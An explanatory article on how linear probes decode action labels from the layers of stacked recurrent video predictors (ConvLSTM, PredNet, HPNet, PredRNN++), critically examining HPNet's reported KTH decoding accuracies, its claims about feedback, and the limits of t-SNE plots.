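# Linear probes of stacked recurrent video predictors: what decoding accuracy does and does not show

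## How stacked video predictors work and how a linear probe reads them

A stacked recurrent video predictor is a neural network with several recurrent layers, one above another, that learns to predict the next frames of a video from earlier ones. A recurrent layer carries some of its activity from each frame to the next, so its state depends on what came earlier in the clip. The network learns only from this prediction task and receives no labels for what the video shows, such as walking or waving.

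If a network trained this way also sorts movements into kinds, its internal activity should differ between walking and waving in a way that is consistent across people. Researchers check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activity of the finished network's hidden units, the internal units whose activity is neither the network's input nor its output. Decoding accuracy is the share of new clips that the probe labels correctly.

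It isn't obvious in advance whether a network must distinguish between actions to predict video. Predicting a waving arm seems to require some record of whether the arm is moving up or down, and that record might well differ from the one for walking. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network could predict quite well without representing waving at all, by shifting each patch of the image a little further in the direction it was already moving.

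### Training on the next frame

At time step $t$ the network has processed the frames up to $x_t$ and produces a guess $\hat{x}_{t+1}$. The training program then compares the guess with the real next frame, pixel by pixel. A common measure of the mismatch is the mean squared error over the $N$ pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_{t+1,i}-\hat{x}_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

The program works out how each weight in the network contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over many thousands of clips. The video itself contains the correct answers, so no person has to label anything. KTH, a widely used dataset of 25 people performing six actions (walking, jogging, running, boxing, hand waving and hand clapping), includes action labels, but the predictor never receives them, and they are used only later, for the probe.

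The idea of using incoming frames as teaching labels for recurrent networks goes back to Elman's work in 1990, according to *A Neurally-Inspired Hierarchical Prediction Network for Spatiotemporal Sequence Learning and Prediction* (Qiu, Huang and Lee, 2019). The model in *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) still uses this idea. It updates a recurrent state at every step, then uses that state and an agent's action to predict a complete code for the next frame.

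### One step of a ConvLSTM

Many of these predictors use a layer called the ConvLSTM, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Convolutional LSTM Network* to forecast rainfall from radar maps. It adapts an older recurrent layer, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a memory state and controls it with gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to set how much of it gets through. The older layer treats its input as one long list of numbers, with no record of which pixels are neighbours. The ConvLSTM instead uses convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over the image, so each location's new state depends on the input and earlier states nearby. Its activity is therefore a stack of maps that keep the spatial layout of the image.

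With $X_t$ for the input, $M_t$ for the new material that the layer could store, $C_t$ for the memory state, $H_t$ for the output and $G$ for the three gates, one step runs as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M_t &= \tanh(U_{\text{new}} * X_t + V_{\text{new}} * H_{t-1} + b_{\text{new}})\\
G^{\text{in}}_t &= \sigma(U_{\text{in}} * X_t + V_{\text{in}} * H_{t-1} + P_{\text{in}}\circ C_{t-1} + b_{\text{in}})\\
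G^{\text{forget}}_t &= \sigma(U_{\text{forget}} * X_t + V_{\text{forget}} * H_{t-1} + P_{\text{forget}}\circ C_{t-1} + b_{\text{forget}})\\
C_t &= G^{\text{forget}}_t\circ C_{t-1} + G^{\text{in}}_t\circ M_t\\
G^{\text{out}}_t &= \sigma(U_{\text{out}} * X_t + V_{\text{out}} * H_{t-1} + P_{\text{out}}\circ C_t + b_{\text{out}})\\
H_t &= G^{\text{out}}_t\circ \tanh(C_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The star stands for convolution, the small circle for elementwise multiplication, and $\sigma$ for a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The $U$s, $V$s, $P$s and $b$s are learned weights and biases. The input gate $G^{\text{in}}_t$ sets how much new information the layer adds to its memory, the forget gate $G^{\text{forget}}_t$ sets how much of the old memory it keeps, and the output gate $G^{\text{out}}_t$ sets how much of the memory it passes to the rest of the network.

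Suppose a single unit at one location has a memory of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and new material of 0.4. Its new memory is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.92$. The unit outputs $0.5 \times \tanh(0.92)$, or about 0.36, if its output gate is 0.5, but only about 0.04 if the output gate is 0.05, even though the memory is the same.

The size of the convolution from one state to the next affects how well the network predicts motion. Shi and colleagues trained two-layer versions on videos of two handwritten digits bouncing around a frame. When this convolution covered 5 by 5 locations, the test loss was 3,734 per sequence. When they reduced it to one location and widened the convolution on the input to keep the network about the same size, the loss rose to 4,783. A one-location convolution can't pass information from a state to neighbouring locations, so what the state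 holds about a moving digit can't follow the digit to its next location.

### Stacking: PredNet as the example

In the simplest stack, the output maps of one ConvLSTM become the input of the next. In PredNet, which Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) introduced in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, each level instead makes its own prediction and passes only the error upward. The design was inspired by predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and forwards the deviations. However, Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, concluded that PredNet does not yet completely follow the theory's principles.

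One level of the stack, with its own recurrent layer and its own prediction, is a module. Module $l$ (counting from 0 at the bottom) contains a target $A_l$, recurrent units $R_l$, a prediction $\hat{A}_l$ of the target, and error units $E_l$. The update rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_l^t &= \text{ConvLSTM}\left(R_l^{t-1},\, E_l^{t-1},\, \text{Upsample}(R_{l+1}^t)\right)\\
\hat{A}_l^t &= \text{ReLU}(\text{Conv}(R_l^t))\\
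D_l^t &= A_l^t-\hat{A}_l^t\\
E_l^t &= \left[\text{ReLU}(D_l^t);\ \text{ReLU}(-D_l^t)\right]\\
A_{l+1}^t &= \text{MaxPool}(\text{ReLU}(\text{Conv}(E_l^t))), \qquad A_0^t = x_t
\end{aligned}
$$

$D_l$ is the target minus the prediction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. MaxPool shrinks a map by keeping the largest value in each small block, and Upsample enlarges it again. The bottom module also caps its prediction at the maximum pixel value.

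Each time step has a top-down pass followed by a bottom-up pass. In the top-down pass, the highest recurrent layer updates its state from its own previous state and error. Each layer below does the same, with the new state of the layer above as an extra input. In the bottom-up pass, the lowest module turns $R_0$ into a predicted frame, compares it with the real one and stores the difference in two sets of error units, one for "brighter than predicted" and one for "darker than predicted". For example, a pixel of brightness 0.7 with a prediction of 0.5 gives the pair (0.2, 0). A convolution of those errors becomes the target for the next module up, which compares it with its own prediction, and this repeats up to the top module.

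The recurrent units at step $t$ update before frame $x_t$ comes in, so they reflect the video only up to frame $x_{t-1}$. At the first step they have received no frames, and the prediction is a uniform grey. When Lotter and colleagues decoded the properties of rotating faces from $R_l$, they decoded fixed properties, such as the starting angle, at the second step and rotation speeds at the third. The units have received one frame by the second step and two by the third, and estimating a speed requires at least two frames.

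PredNet's training loss is a weighted sum of the activity of the error units:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t,\,l} \lambda_t\,\lambda_l\,\overline{E}_l^{\,t}$$

Here $\overline{E}_l^{\,t}$ is the average activity of the error units in module $l$ at step $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is 0 for the first step and 1 afterwards. The weights $\lambda_l$ define two versions of the network. The $L_0$ version counts only the lowest module's error ($\lambda_0 = 1$, all others 0), so it is trained only to predict pixels accurately. The $L_{all}$ version also gives the upper modules a small weight ($\lambda_0 = 1$, all others 0.1). The $L_0$ version predicted frames slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0152 on the rotating faces against 0.0157 for $L_{all}$. Repeating the previous frame gave an error of 0.125. Weighting all modules equally made the predictions considerably worse.

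Training with $L_0$ does not push an upper module's $\hat{A}_l$ to resemble its target. The module still subtracts one from the other, but Lotter and colleagues describe the operation in these modules as "essentially unconstrained and learnable". The upper "error" units may therefore carry any signal that helps the bottom module predict pixels.

*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) models the visual cortex with a different kind of stack, made of three groups of 800 ordinary recurrent units without gates. The first group predicts the next frame, the second predicts the first group's next activity, and the third predicts the second's. Signals take one time step to pass from each group to the next, so the third group lags two frames behind the first.

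### Which activity to read

Papers differ in which part of such a module they probe. They usually probe the recurrent output, which is $H_t$ in the ConvLSTM equations and $R_l$ in PredNet, but a probe can also read the memory state $C_t$. As the output gate example showed, a unit can hold information in memory while its output is almost zero, so a probe on the output can miss what a probe on the memory would find. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2015) plotted decoding from both during training, in a forerunner of PredNet with a single LSTM layer.

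Some architectures also have feedforward features, which a convolutional path computes from the incoming frames before any recurrent processing. The letter $R$ stands for these features in HPNet, the four-module predictor of Qiu and colleagues, but for recurrent output in PredNet.

Error units are nearly inactive when the prediction is good, so a perfectly predicted movement would leave nothing in them for a probe to read. A classifier can also read several states together. The action classifier in *Predictive Coding Networks Meet Action Recognition* (2019) pools several of PredNet's states and joins them into one long feature, which may help it classify but leaves unclear which state supplied the useful information.

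In a network with feedback, the lowest layer's state also depends on the layers above it. PredNet's $R_0$ receives input from $R_1$, which receives input from $R_2$, so a probe of $R_0$ also reads information passed down from the upper modules.

### The probing procedure

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) described how to probe image classifiers layer by layer. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The steps for a video predictor are as follows.

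1. Freeze the weights. If the predictor could still change while the probe trains, the labels would leak into it. Alain and Bengio either block the training signal at the border between probe and network or save all the activity to disk and fit the probe to the files. Recent work keeps to the same rule: in *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) only the probe learns, while the encoder under study stays fixed.

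2. Run labelled clips through the network, starting each one from a blank state so that nothing carries over from the clip before.

3. Choose a layer and a time step. The step can fall while real frames are still coming in, or during dead reckoning, when the input has stopped and the predictor runs on its own predicted frames. A probe from one step may fail at another. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues showed their network a handwritten digit followed by frames of noise, and trained a linear decoder to name the digit. A decoder from the moment of the digit itself did no better than guessing on later frames, but decoders that they retrained for each delay could still read the digit.

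4. Turn the activity into a list of numbers. Flattening keeps every unit at every location, as *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) does with eight-frame clips. Pooling averages each map into one number or a few, which saves a great deal of space and discards where in the picture things happened. The second module of the PredNet for rotating faces has 32 maps of 32 by 32 locations. Flattened, that makes 32,768 numbers per time step; averaged over each whole map, it makes 32. Alain and Bengio also used a fixed random subset of 1,000 features for layers that were too large to handle.

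5. Split the clips by person. KTH has 2,391 sequences from 25 people in four settings, which works out at about four sequences for each person, action and setting. A random split would put near-copies on both sides, and the probe could score well by recognising a coat. A common division, found in *Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction* (2017) and also in Qiu and colleagues' work, trains on persons 1 to 16 and tests on persons 17 to 25. Long continuous recordings pose the same problem in another form. For driving videos, Lotter and colleagues (2016) held out a continuous stretch of each one and threw away the ten frames on either side of it.

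6. Fit the probe on the training clips, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a flattened layer can have far more numbers than there are clips. Sixteen people supply roughly 1,500 KTH sequences, and in a space of 32,768 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,500 points perfectly, even if someone has shuffled the labels. The strength of the penalty should come from a third set of clips, outside both the training and the test sets.

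7. Score the probe on the held-out clips, and repeat from step 3 for the next layer.

When the target is a quantity such as speed or angle, a linear regression replaces the classifier. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the probe accounts for. A probe that always predicts the target's average scores zero.

### The formula, with two units and two movements

Let $h$ be the list of numbers from one layer for one clip. The softmax probe of Alain and Bengio multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias $b$ for each class and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

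$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh+b), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s = Wh+b$$

Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the correct labels of the $n$ training clips get high probability, while the penalty, with strength $\alpha$, holds the weights down:

$$\min_{W,b}\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\log p_{y_m}(h_m) + \alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a merely local optimum. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a common alternative, also scores each class with a weighted sum, but it picks the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest training clips, while allowing some clips to fall on the wrong side.

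Now suppose a layer has just two units, and a probe has to tell walking from waving. After fitting, the walking score is $2h_1 - h_2$ and the waving score is $-h_1 + 2h_2 + 0.3$. (The numbers are invented.) Four held-out clips come out like this:

| True movement | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Walking score | Waving score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | Walking |
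| Walking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Waving |
| Waving | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.7 | Waving |
| Waving | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | Waving |

For the first clip, the softmax gives walking a probability of $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+e^{0})$, about 0.82. The probe classifies three of the four clips correctly, so its decoding accuracy is 75%.

### What "linearly decodable" means

Each clip in the table can be plotted as a point, with the first unit's activity on one axis and the second's on the other. The two scores are equal along the straight line $h_1 = h_2 + 0.1$. The probe labels points on one side of the line "walking" and points on the other "waving". With three units the boundary is a plane, and with thousands it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. With six actions, the probe divides the space into six regions with flat boundaries.

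A label is linearly decodable from a layer to the extent that a flat boundary, defined by a weighted sum of the units and a threshold, puts new clips on the correct side. A layer can contain all the information needed to identify a label even when no flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose a layer has two units, and walking clips land at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) while waving clips land at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The two units together determine the movement, because their values match only when the person is walking, but no straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side.

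Alain and Bengio build their method on this distinction. In a network that passes signals one way, a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it, because it computes everything from that layer. A probe may still do better on the later layer, because the network has rearranged the information into a form that a flat boundary can use. Their example compares a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. Both hold the same information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger in time. The limit on information doesn't apply straightforwardly to a stacked recurrent predictor, because its upper layers have their own memories and send signals back down.

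Another difference is that Alain and Bengio probed networks for the same image categories that those networks had learned to name. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block they tested. Training a classifier directly pushes its last layer to make the categories linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio regarded any separability in earlier layers as a by-product of this. A video predictor has no layer trained specifically to separate walking from waving. If a probe does better on one of its layers than on another, the difference has to come from the frame-prediction loss, the architecture or the videos.

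## Accuracy by depth: six human actions in a four-module predictor

In *Visual Sequence Learning in Hierarchical Prediction Networks and Primate Visual Cortex*, Qiu, Huang and Lee trained their four-module video predictor, HPNet (Hierarchical Prediction Network), on KTH and then classified the action in each clip from the activity of each module. Accuracy was 26% from the bottom module and 63% from the top one, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six actions.

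They presented the work at NeurIPS 2019, and their earlier preprint contains a few extra scores. The rise in accuracy with depth is large. They think feedback from the upper modules organises activity by type of movement, even in the lowest module. But according to the network's equations, the units they decoded receive no feedback while the network is running, so the scores in the lowest module could have several other explanations.

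### How a module of HPNet works

Like PredNet, HPNet is a stack of modules that each make their own predictions, but it passes features of the video up the stack as well as prediction errors. Qiu and colleagues designed it as a model of the visual cortex. Its modules represent successive visual areas, from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to the object-recognition area IT.

HPNet takes in video in blocks of five frames, with no overlap between blocks. KTH has 25 frames per second, so one block lasts a fifth of a second. For block $k$, module $l$ (counting from 1 at the bottom) has an input $I_l$, features $R_l$, a recurrent output $H_l$, a prediction $P_l$ and an error signal $E_l$:

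$$
\begin{aligned}
R_l^k &= R_l^{k-1} + K_l * (I_l^k - I_l^{k-1})\\
I_{l+1}^k &= \text{MaxPool}(\text{ReLU}(R_l^k)), \qquad I_1^k = \text{five video frames}\\
H_l^k &= \text{3DConvLSTM}\left(H_l^{k-1},\ E_l^{k-1},\ \text{MaxPool}(\text{ReLU}(R_{l-1}^k, E_{l-1}^k)),\ \text{Upsample}(H_{l+1}^k)\right)\\
P_l^k &= \text{ReLU}(\text{Conv}(H_l^k))\\
E_l^k &= \text{Conv}(I_l^k - P_l^k)
\end{aligned}
$$

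The first two lines are the feedforward path, where $K_l$ is a set of learned convolution weights. The network applies these weights only to the change since the previous block and adds the result to the features it already has. Much of a KTH frame is a still background, so most of the changes are zero and the network can skip them, which cut training time by 13%. Pooling then halves the resolution, and the result becomes the input of the next module.

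The third line describes the recurrent layer, a 3D ConvLSTM. It slides its weights along the frames within a block as well as across the image, so its state has a time axis in addition to the two spatial ones. HPNet's convolutions cover 3 by 3 locations and 3 frames. The layer combines its own previous output and error with features and errors from the module below and with feedback, $H_{l+1}$, which is the recurrent output of the module above. Qiu and colleagues give the exact order of updates within a step in an algorithm in their supplement.

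The last two lines turn the recurrent output into a prediction of the module's input and compute the error. Training minimises the squared errors of all the modules together:

$$L = \sum_k \lambda_k \sum_l \frac{\lambda_l}{n_l} \sum \left(I_l^k - P_l^k\right)^2$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of units in module $l$, the innermost sum runs over those units, and the $\lambda$s weight the time steps and modules. The bottom module's target is real video, while the upper modules predict features that the network has learned.

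### Training on KTH and reading the modules

Qiu and colleagues used the usual split by person, training on 108,717 sequences from 16 people and testing on 4,086 from the other nine. They cropped each frame to the central 120 by 120 pixels and shrank it to 64 by 64. Each sequence had 40 frames. In the tests, the network received the first 20 frames (four blocks) of real video, then had to predict the other 20 without seeing any more real video.

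They compared HPNet with PredNet and a third predictor, PredRNN++. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2018) built PredRNN++ from a stack of four modified ConvLSTM layers, each with two memories. One memory passes forward in time within a layer. The other passes up through the layers at each time step, then from the top layer to the bottom layer at the next step.

Qiu and colleagues reported these scores for the 20 dead-reckoned KTH frames. SSIM measures how similar two images are and reaches 1 for a perfect match.

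| Predictor | SSIM | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| HPNet, five-frame blocks | 0.882 | 80.3 |
| PredRNN++ | 0.865 | 86.7 |
| HPNet, single frames | 0.701 | 103.4 |
| PredNet | 0.656 | 108.9 |

HPNet did best of the three models only when it processed frames in blocks. When it processed single frames, as the other two models do, it did a little better than PredNet and much worse than PredRNN++.

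To find out what the modules had learned, Qiu and colleagues also trained block versions of HPNet with one, two and three modules. They ran 600 test sequences through the networks and took the features $R_l$ from every module during the 20 dead-reckoned frames. They plotted these features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions, and measured how accurately they could decode the six actions from the features.

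The paper's main text doesn't name the classifier, so it is unclear whether the scores come from a linear probe. A more flexible classifier could reach the same accuracy on activity that isn't linearly decodable. The text also doesn't explain how clips were divided between training and testing the classifier. If the 600 sequences follow the split used for prediction, they all come from the nine test people. If the classifier was then trained on some of these sequences and tested on others, the same person could appear in both sets.

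### The scores

For the networks with four layers, the decoding accuracies were:

| Predictor | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNet | 26% | 41% | 57% | 63% |
| PredNet | 19% | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| PredRNN++ | 19% | 30% | 28% | 18% |

HPNet's accuracy rises from each module to the next. PredNet stays near chance throughout. PredRNN++ is most accurate in its middle layers and falls back almost to chance at the top.

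The bottom module's accuracy was also higher in taller networks. In the preprint, it was about 16%, or chance level, when the module was alone, and 19% with one module above it. The preprint then gives 26% after higher modules were added, but refers readers to a plot that the caption assigns to the three-module network. The conference paper makes clear that the 26% is for the four-module network. Its table lists 26% for layer 1 in the same row as 63% for layer 4, and its text describes both as modules of that network. The preprint's reference to the plot is probably a mistake. If the plot's panels run from the bottom module up, as their labels suggest, it doesn't show a first module at all.

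A classifier could reach 26% accuracy by making a fairly crude distinction. In three of the KTH actions (walking, jogging and running), the person moves across the frame, while the other three mostly involve the arms. A classifier that separated these two groups perfectly and guessed within each group would score 33% on equal numbers of each action. Accuracy is below 33% for the bottom module of HPNet and every layer of PredRNN++. It is above 33% for the upper three modules of HPNet, so they must also carry information that separates actions within at least one of the groups. Qiu and colleagues report only averages over the six actions, so their results don't show which actions the classifier confused.

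### The case for feedback

Qiu and colleagues conclude from these results that HPNet learns a hierarchy of features, in which higher modules represent increasingly complex patterns of movement. They think PredNet scores near chance because it passes errors up through its layers and so does not learn such a hierarchy. They also suggest that HPNet's representations may be why it predicts further ahead, although a network does not necessarily use a label just because researchers can decode it.

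Qiu and colleagues also infer that feedback makes even the units in the bottom module sensitive to "global movement and image patterns". Each of these units responds to a tiny patch of the image, yet decoding from them improved when the network had more modules, and the t-SNE plots showed more distinct clusters.

They connect this with an experiment on two monkeys. Over more than a week, they showed the animals the same 20 short clips every day, along with 20 others that changed daily, and recorded from neurons in V2, an early visual area. At first the neurons responded equally to both sets, but after two or three days the later part of their response to the familiar clips became weaker. This effect disappeared when the experimenters shrank the visible part of the clips from 8 degrees of the visual field to 3, barely larger than the area that a single neuron responds to. The effect therefore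 depended on parts of the clip outside that area.

Similarly, after 2,000 more passes of training on a set of familiar clips, HPNet's error units, prediction units and $R$ units all responded less to those clips than to unfamiliar ones. The effect was smaller in PredNet and PredRNN++. Qiu and colleagues write that the reduced response in the $R$ and prediction units has yet to be explained.

The monkey experiment supports the idea that an early visual area can be sensitive to a whole scene. It is less relevant to the decoding scores, because a weaker response to familiar clips does not by itself distinguish walking from waving. HPNet's equations also limit the comparison with the cortex.

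### Where feedback enters the equations

Feedback enters HPNet through $H$, and the scores come from $R$. No equation for $R$ contains $H$, $P$ or $E$. The following argument is an inference from those equations, and Qiu and colleagues do not discuss it.

The update rule for $R$ looks recurrent, because it starts from the previous value, but the history cancels out. Take a single weight of 2 and an input that goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.4. The network processes the first value in full and gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. It then adds $2 \times 0.2$ and gets 1.4, and next adds $2 \times (-0.3)$ and gets 0.8. That is exactly $2 \times 0.4$, the weight times the current input. In general, as long as the network doesn't round small changes to zero:

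$$R_l^k = K_l * I_l^k$$

So $R_1$ is a filtered copy of the five frames in the current block. It contains nothing from earlier blocks or from the modules above. $R_2$, $R_3$ and $R_4$ come from further filtering of the same five frames. If two HPNets had the same feedforward weights and received the same frames, their $R$ units would have identical activity, even if their feedback connections differed.

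The filter in the bottom module is also linear, because the ReLU comes after $R_1$. A linear probe on all of $R_1$ therefore computes a weighted sum of pixels, and a probe on the raw pixels of those five frames could in principle compute the same sum.

A probe can recognise a whole-body movement even though each unit covers only a small patch of the image, because it reads many units from all over the image at once. It can combine a unit that detects motion near the feet with one that detects motion near the hands, even if neither unit receives information from outside its own patch. A probe can therefore decode an action from the bottom module even if that module receives no feedback.

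Feedback could therefore affect $R_1$ only by changing the weights $K_1$ during training or by changing the frames that the network receives during dead reckoning.

### Changes in the weights

During training, the error in the predicted frames depends on $H_1$, which depends on $H_2$ through the feedback connection, and $H_2$ depends on $R_1$. Training can therefore adjust $K_1$ to make the bottom module's features more useful to the modules above, which improves the predicted frames. The reduced response to familiar clips is evidence that something like this happens, because if the network was receiving real frames at the time, the responses of its $R$ units could only have changed if their weights had.

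But adding modules changes the training loss as well as the feedback. Each new module adds its own error in predicting a set of learned features. The network can reduce that error by predicting the features better or by learning features that are easier to predict. Features that stay constant throughout a clip are very easy to predict, and the type of action is constant in a KTH clip. The extra loss could therefore push the lower modules towards features that separate actions, even in a network with no feedback connections.

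Another difference is that $K_1$ may be untrained in the one-module network. In the published equations, only module $l+1$ uses $R_l$, so without a second module, $R_1$ does not affect the predictions or the loss. Training would then leave $K_1$ at its random starting values, unless the error signal $E_1$ uses the same weights, which the main text does not specify. The rise from 16% to 19% when a second module is added might therefore reflect only the difference between random and trained weights.

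$R_4$, the top layer of the four-module network, also feeds into nothing, so the layer with the highest accuracy may have been an untrained, random filter on top of three trained ones. This wouldn't make the 63% wrong, because a random filter can preserve a distinction that the layers below have made.

Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by training a four-module HPNet without the connections from $H_{l+1}$ to $H_l$ and decoding its bottom module. If accuracy stayed at 26%, feedback would not be needed to reach it. The main text reports no such comparison.

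### Better predicted video

The other route is through the frames. Qiu and colleagues decoded the actions during dead reckoning, when, they explain, PredNet and PredRNN++ received their own predicted frames as input. They don't say this explicitly about HPNet, but its $R$ units require an input at every step, so it presumably did too.

In that case $R_1$ was a filtered copy of video the network had generated, and its decoding accuracy depended on how good that video was. Suppose a one-module network turns a waving arm into a grey smear within ten frames, while a four-module network keeps the arm sharp and moving. A classifier would then recognise waving more accurately from the four-module network's $R_1$, even if both networks had the same weights $K_1$.

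Qiu and colleagues found that adding modules tended to improve prediction up to about four modules, but a fifth made little difference to the SSIM. The rise from 16% to 26% could therefore reflect better predicted video, with no change in how the bottom module represents movement.

Feedback might still be the ultimate cause. The predicted frames come from $H_1$, which receives feedback, so information from the upper modules could keep the arm waving in the predicted video. But that information would then reach $R_1$ as pixels, which anyone watching the video could also see. Saying that feedback affects $R_1$ in this way is a much weaker claim than saying that it has reorganised the bottom module into clusters of meaning.

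Decoding during the first 20 frames would remove the problem, because every network receives the same real video in those frames. Researchers could also run the four-module network's predicted video through the bottom filter of the one-module network. If accuracy rose to 26%, the predicted video would explain the whole difference in accuracy.

However, predicted video can't explain the rise from 26% to 63% within the four-module network. All four modules process the same generated frames, so any blur affects them all equally. The filtering changes from one module to the next. With 3 by 3 convolutions and pooling over 2 by 2 locations, a unit covers a patch 3 pixels wide in $R_1$, 8 in $R_2$, 18 in $R_3$ and 38 in $R_4$, which is more than half the width of the frame. A unit in the top module can therefore respond to an arm and a torso together. The layers also differ in their number of units,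 which can affect a classifier's score.

The evidence for the feature hierarchy is considerably better than the evidence for feedback. The four scores come from one network and one set of videos, and they rise at every level. This fits the idea that successive layers of filtering make the type of action easier to decode, but it doesn't establish that learning to predict video produced the improvement.

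### The comparison with PredNet and PredRNN++

The gap between models is larger than the gap between versions of HPNet. The best layer of PredRNN++ reached 30% accuracy, less than half of HPNet's 63%. Video prediction quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two models had similar SSIM scores, 0.865 and 0.882.

The PredRNN++ figure is slightly doubtful. Wang and colleagues had already published the same SSIM, 0.865, for their own KTH test, which used frames of 128 by 128 pixels and gave the network 10 real frames before the 20 predicted ones. Qiu and colleagues used smaller frames and 20 real ones. They write that they trained all the models on their own 40-frame sequences, so the match may be a coincidence.

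A bigger problem is that the scores come from different kinds of units. Qiu and colleagues decoded the feedforward features $R_l$ in HPNet but, according to the preprint, the outputs of the LSTM layers in PredNet and PredRNN++. The corresponding units in HPNet are the recurrent outputs $H_l$, and neither the preprint nor the main text of the conference paper gives decoding scores for them.

HPNet's $R$ units represent the block that has just come in, while a recurrent output has to support a prediction of what comes next. That prediction may require a lot of detail about position and brightness that doesn't help identify the action. HPNet's own recurrent outputs might have scored well below 63%. Without those scores, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the choice of units.

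The models also differ in how many frames they process at once. HPNet computes its features from five frames together, with filters that span three of them, so the filters can respond directly to motion. PredNet and PredRNN++ receive one frame at a time and must keep any motion information in their recurrent state. The single-frame version of HPNet would have been a closer comparison, but the decoding scores come from the block version.

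The top layer of PredRNN++ is the closest to the predicted image, whereas HPNet's top module is the furthest from it. The fall in accuracy from 28% to 18% at the top of PredRNN++ is therefore not very surprising, because that layer has to produce pixels, and a general description of the action might be more useful in the middle of the stack.

PredRNN++ is also a poor example of a network without feedback, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as having no explicit feedback between its LSTM layers. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the bottom layer receives one of its two memories from the top layer at the previous time step, so information can travel down the stack one frame later. Its 19% accuracy in layer 1 therefore doesn't show how well a bottom layer does without input from higher layers.

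### What a t-SNE plot can establish

The remaining evidence for clusters in the lowest module is visual. In the t-SNE plots, the actions formed more distinct groups in the lower modules when the network had more modules above them.

To make such a plot, t-SNE first turns the distances between data points into probabilities of being neighbours. For points $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_m - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

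The program sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The researcher chooses this number, called the perplexity. The program then places the points on a page, computes similar probabilities from their positions there, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can make them.

This procedure preserves which points are relatively close, but can lose how large the differences are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same plot can come from data with strong clusters and from data with almost none. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same amount $C$ to every squared distance leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential in the numerator and denominator is multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels.

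For example, points in two groups might be 1 unit from members of their own group and 3 units from members of the other. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,001 and 1,009, which correspond to distances of about 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster separation in which 1 is the maximum and 0 means almost no separation, falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Yet t-SNE would produce the same plots before and after this change.

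Bergam and colleagues did this with real single-cell data and obtained a nearly identical plot from a version with far weaker clusters. They also found that very small changes in distance can produce completely different plots when all the points are about equally far apart, as often happens in high-dimensional data. This is a concern for HPNet because the activity of a network layer has thousands of dimensions.

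t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes datasets where this happened even though the clusters were clear, and changing the perplexity did not fix it. A shapeless plot for the one-module network is therefore weak evidence that its activity had no structure.

The plots can still help researchers decide what to measure, and Qiu and colleagues went on to measure decoding accuracy. It was 26% for the bottom module of the four-module network. If that module's activity fell into well-separated clusters that matched the six actions, even a simple classifier should have scored much higher.

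## How far above guessing a score must be

The bottom module of HPNet scored 26% on six actions when it had three modules above it and 19% when it had one. Guessing gives about 17%. To tell whether either score is better than guessing, we need to know what a classifier with no information would score on the same clips and how much that score could vary by chance. Qiu and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests, so readers have to estimate both.

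### What "chance" means

The chance level is the accuracy expected of a classifier that has no information about the label. With $c$ classes, researchers usually take it to be $1/c$, which is 16.7% for six actions. A classifier that picks each label with equal probability averages this score on any set of clips. But if some actions are more common than others, a classifier can beat $1/c$ by always giving the most common label, without using the network's activity.

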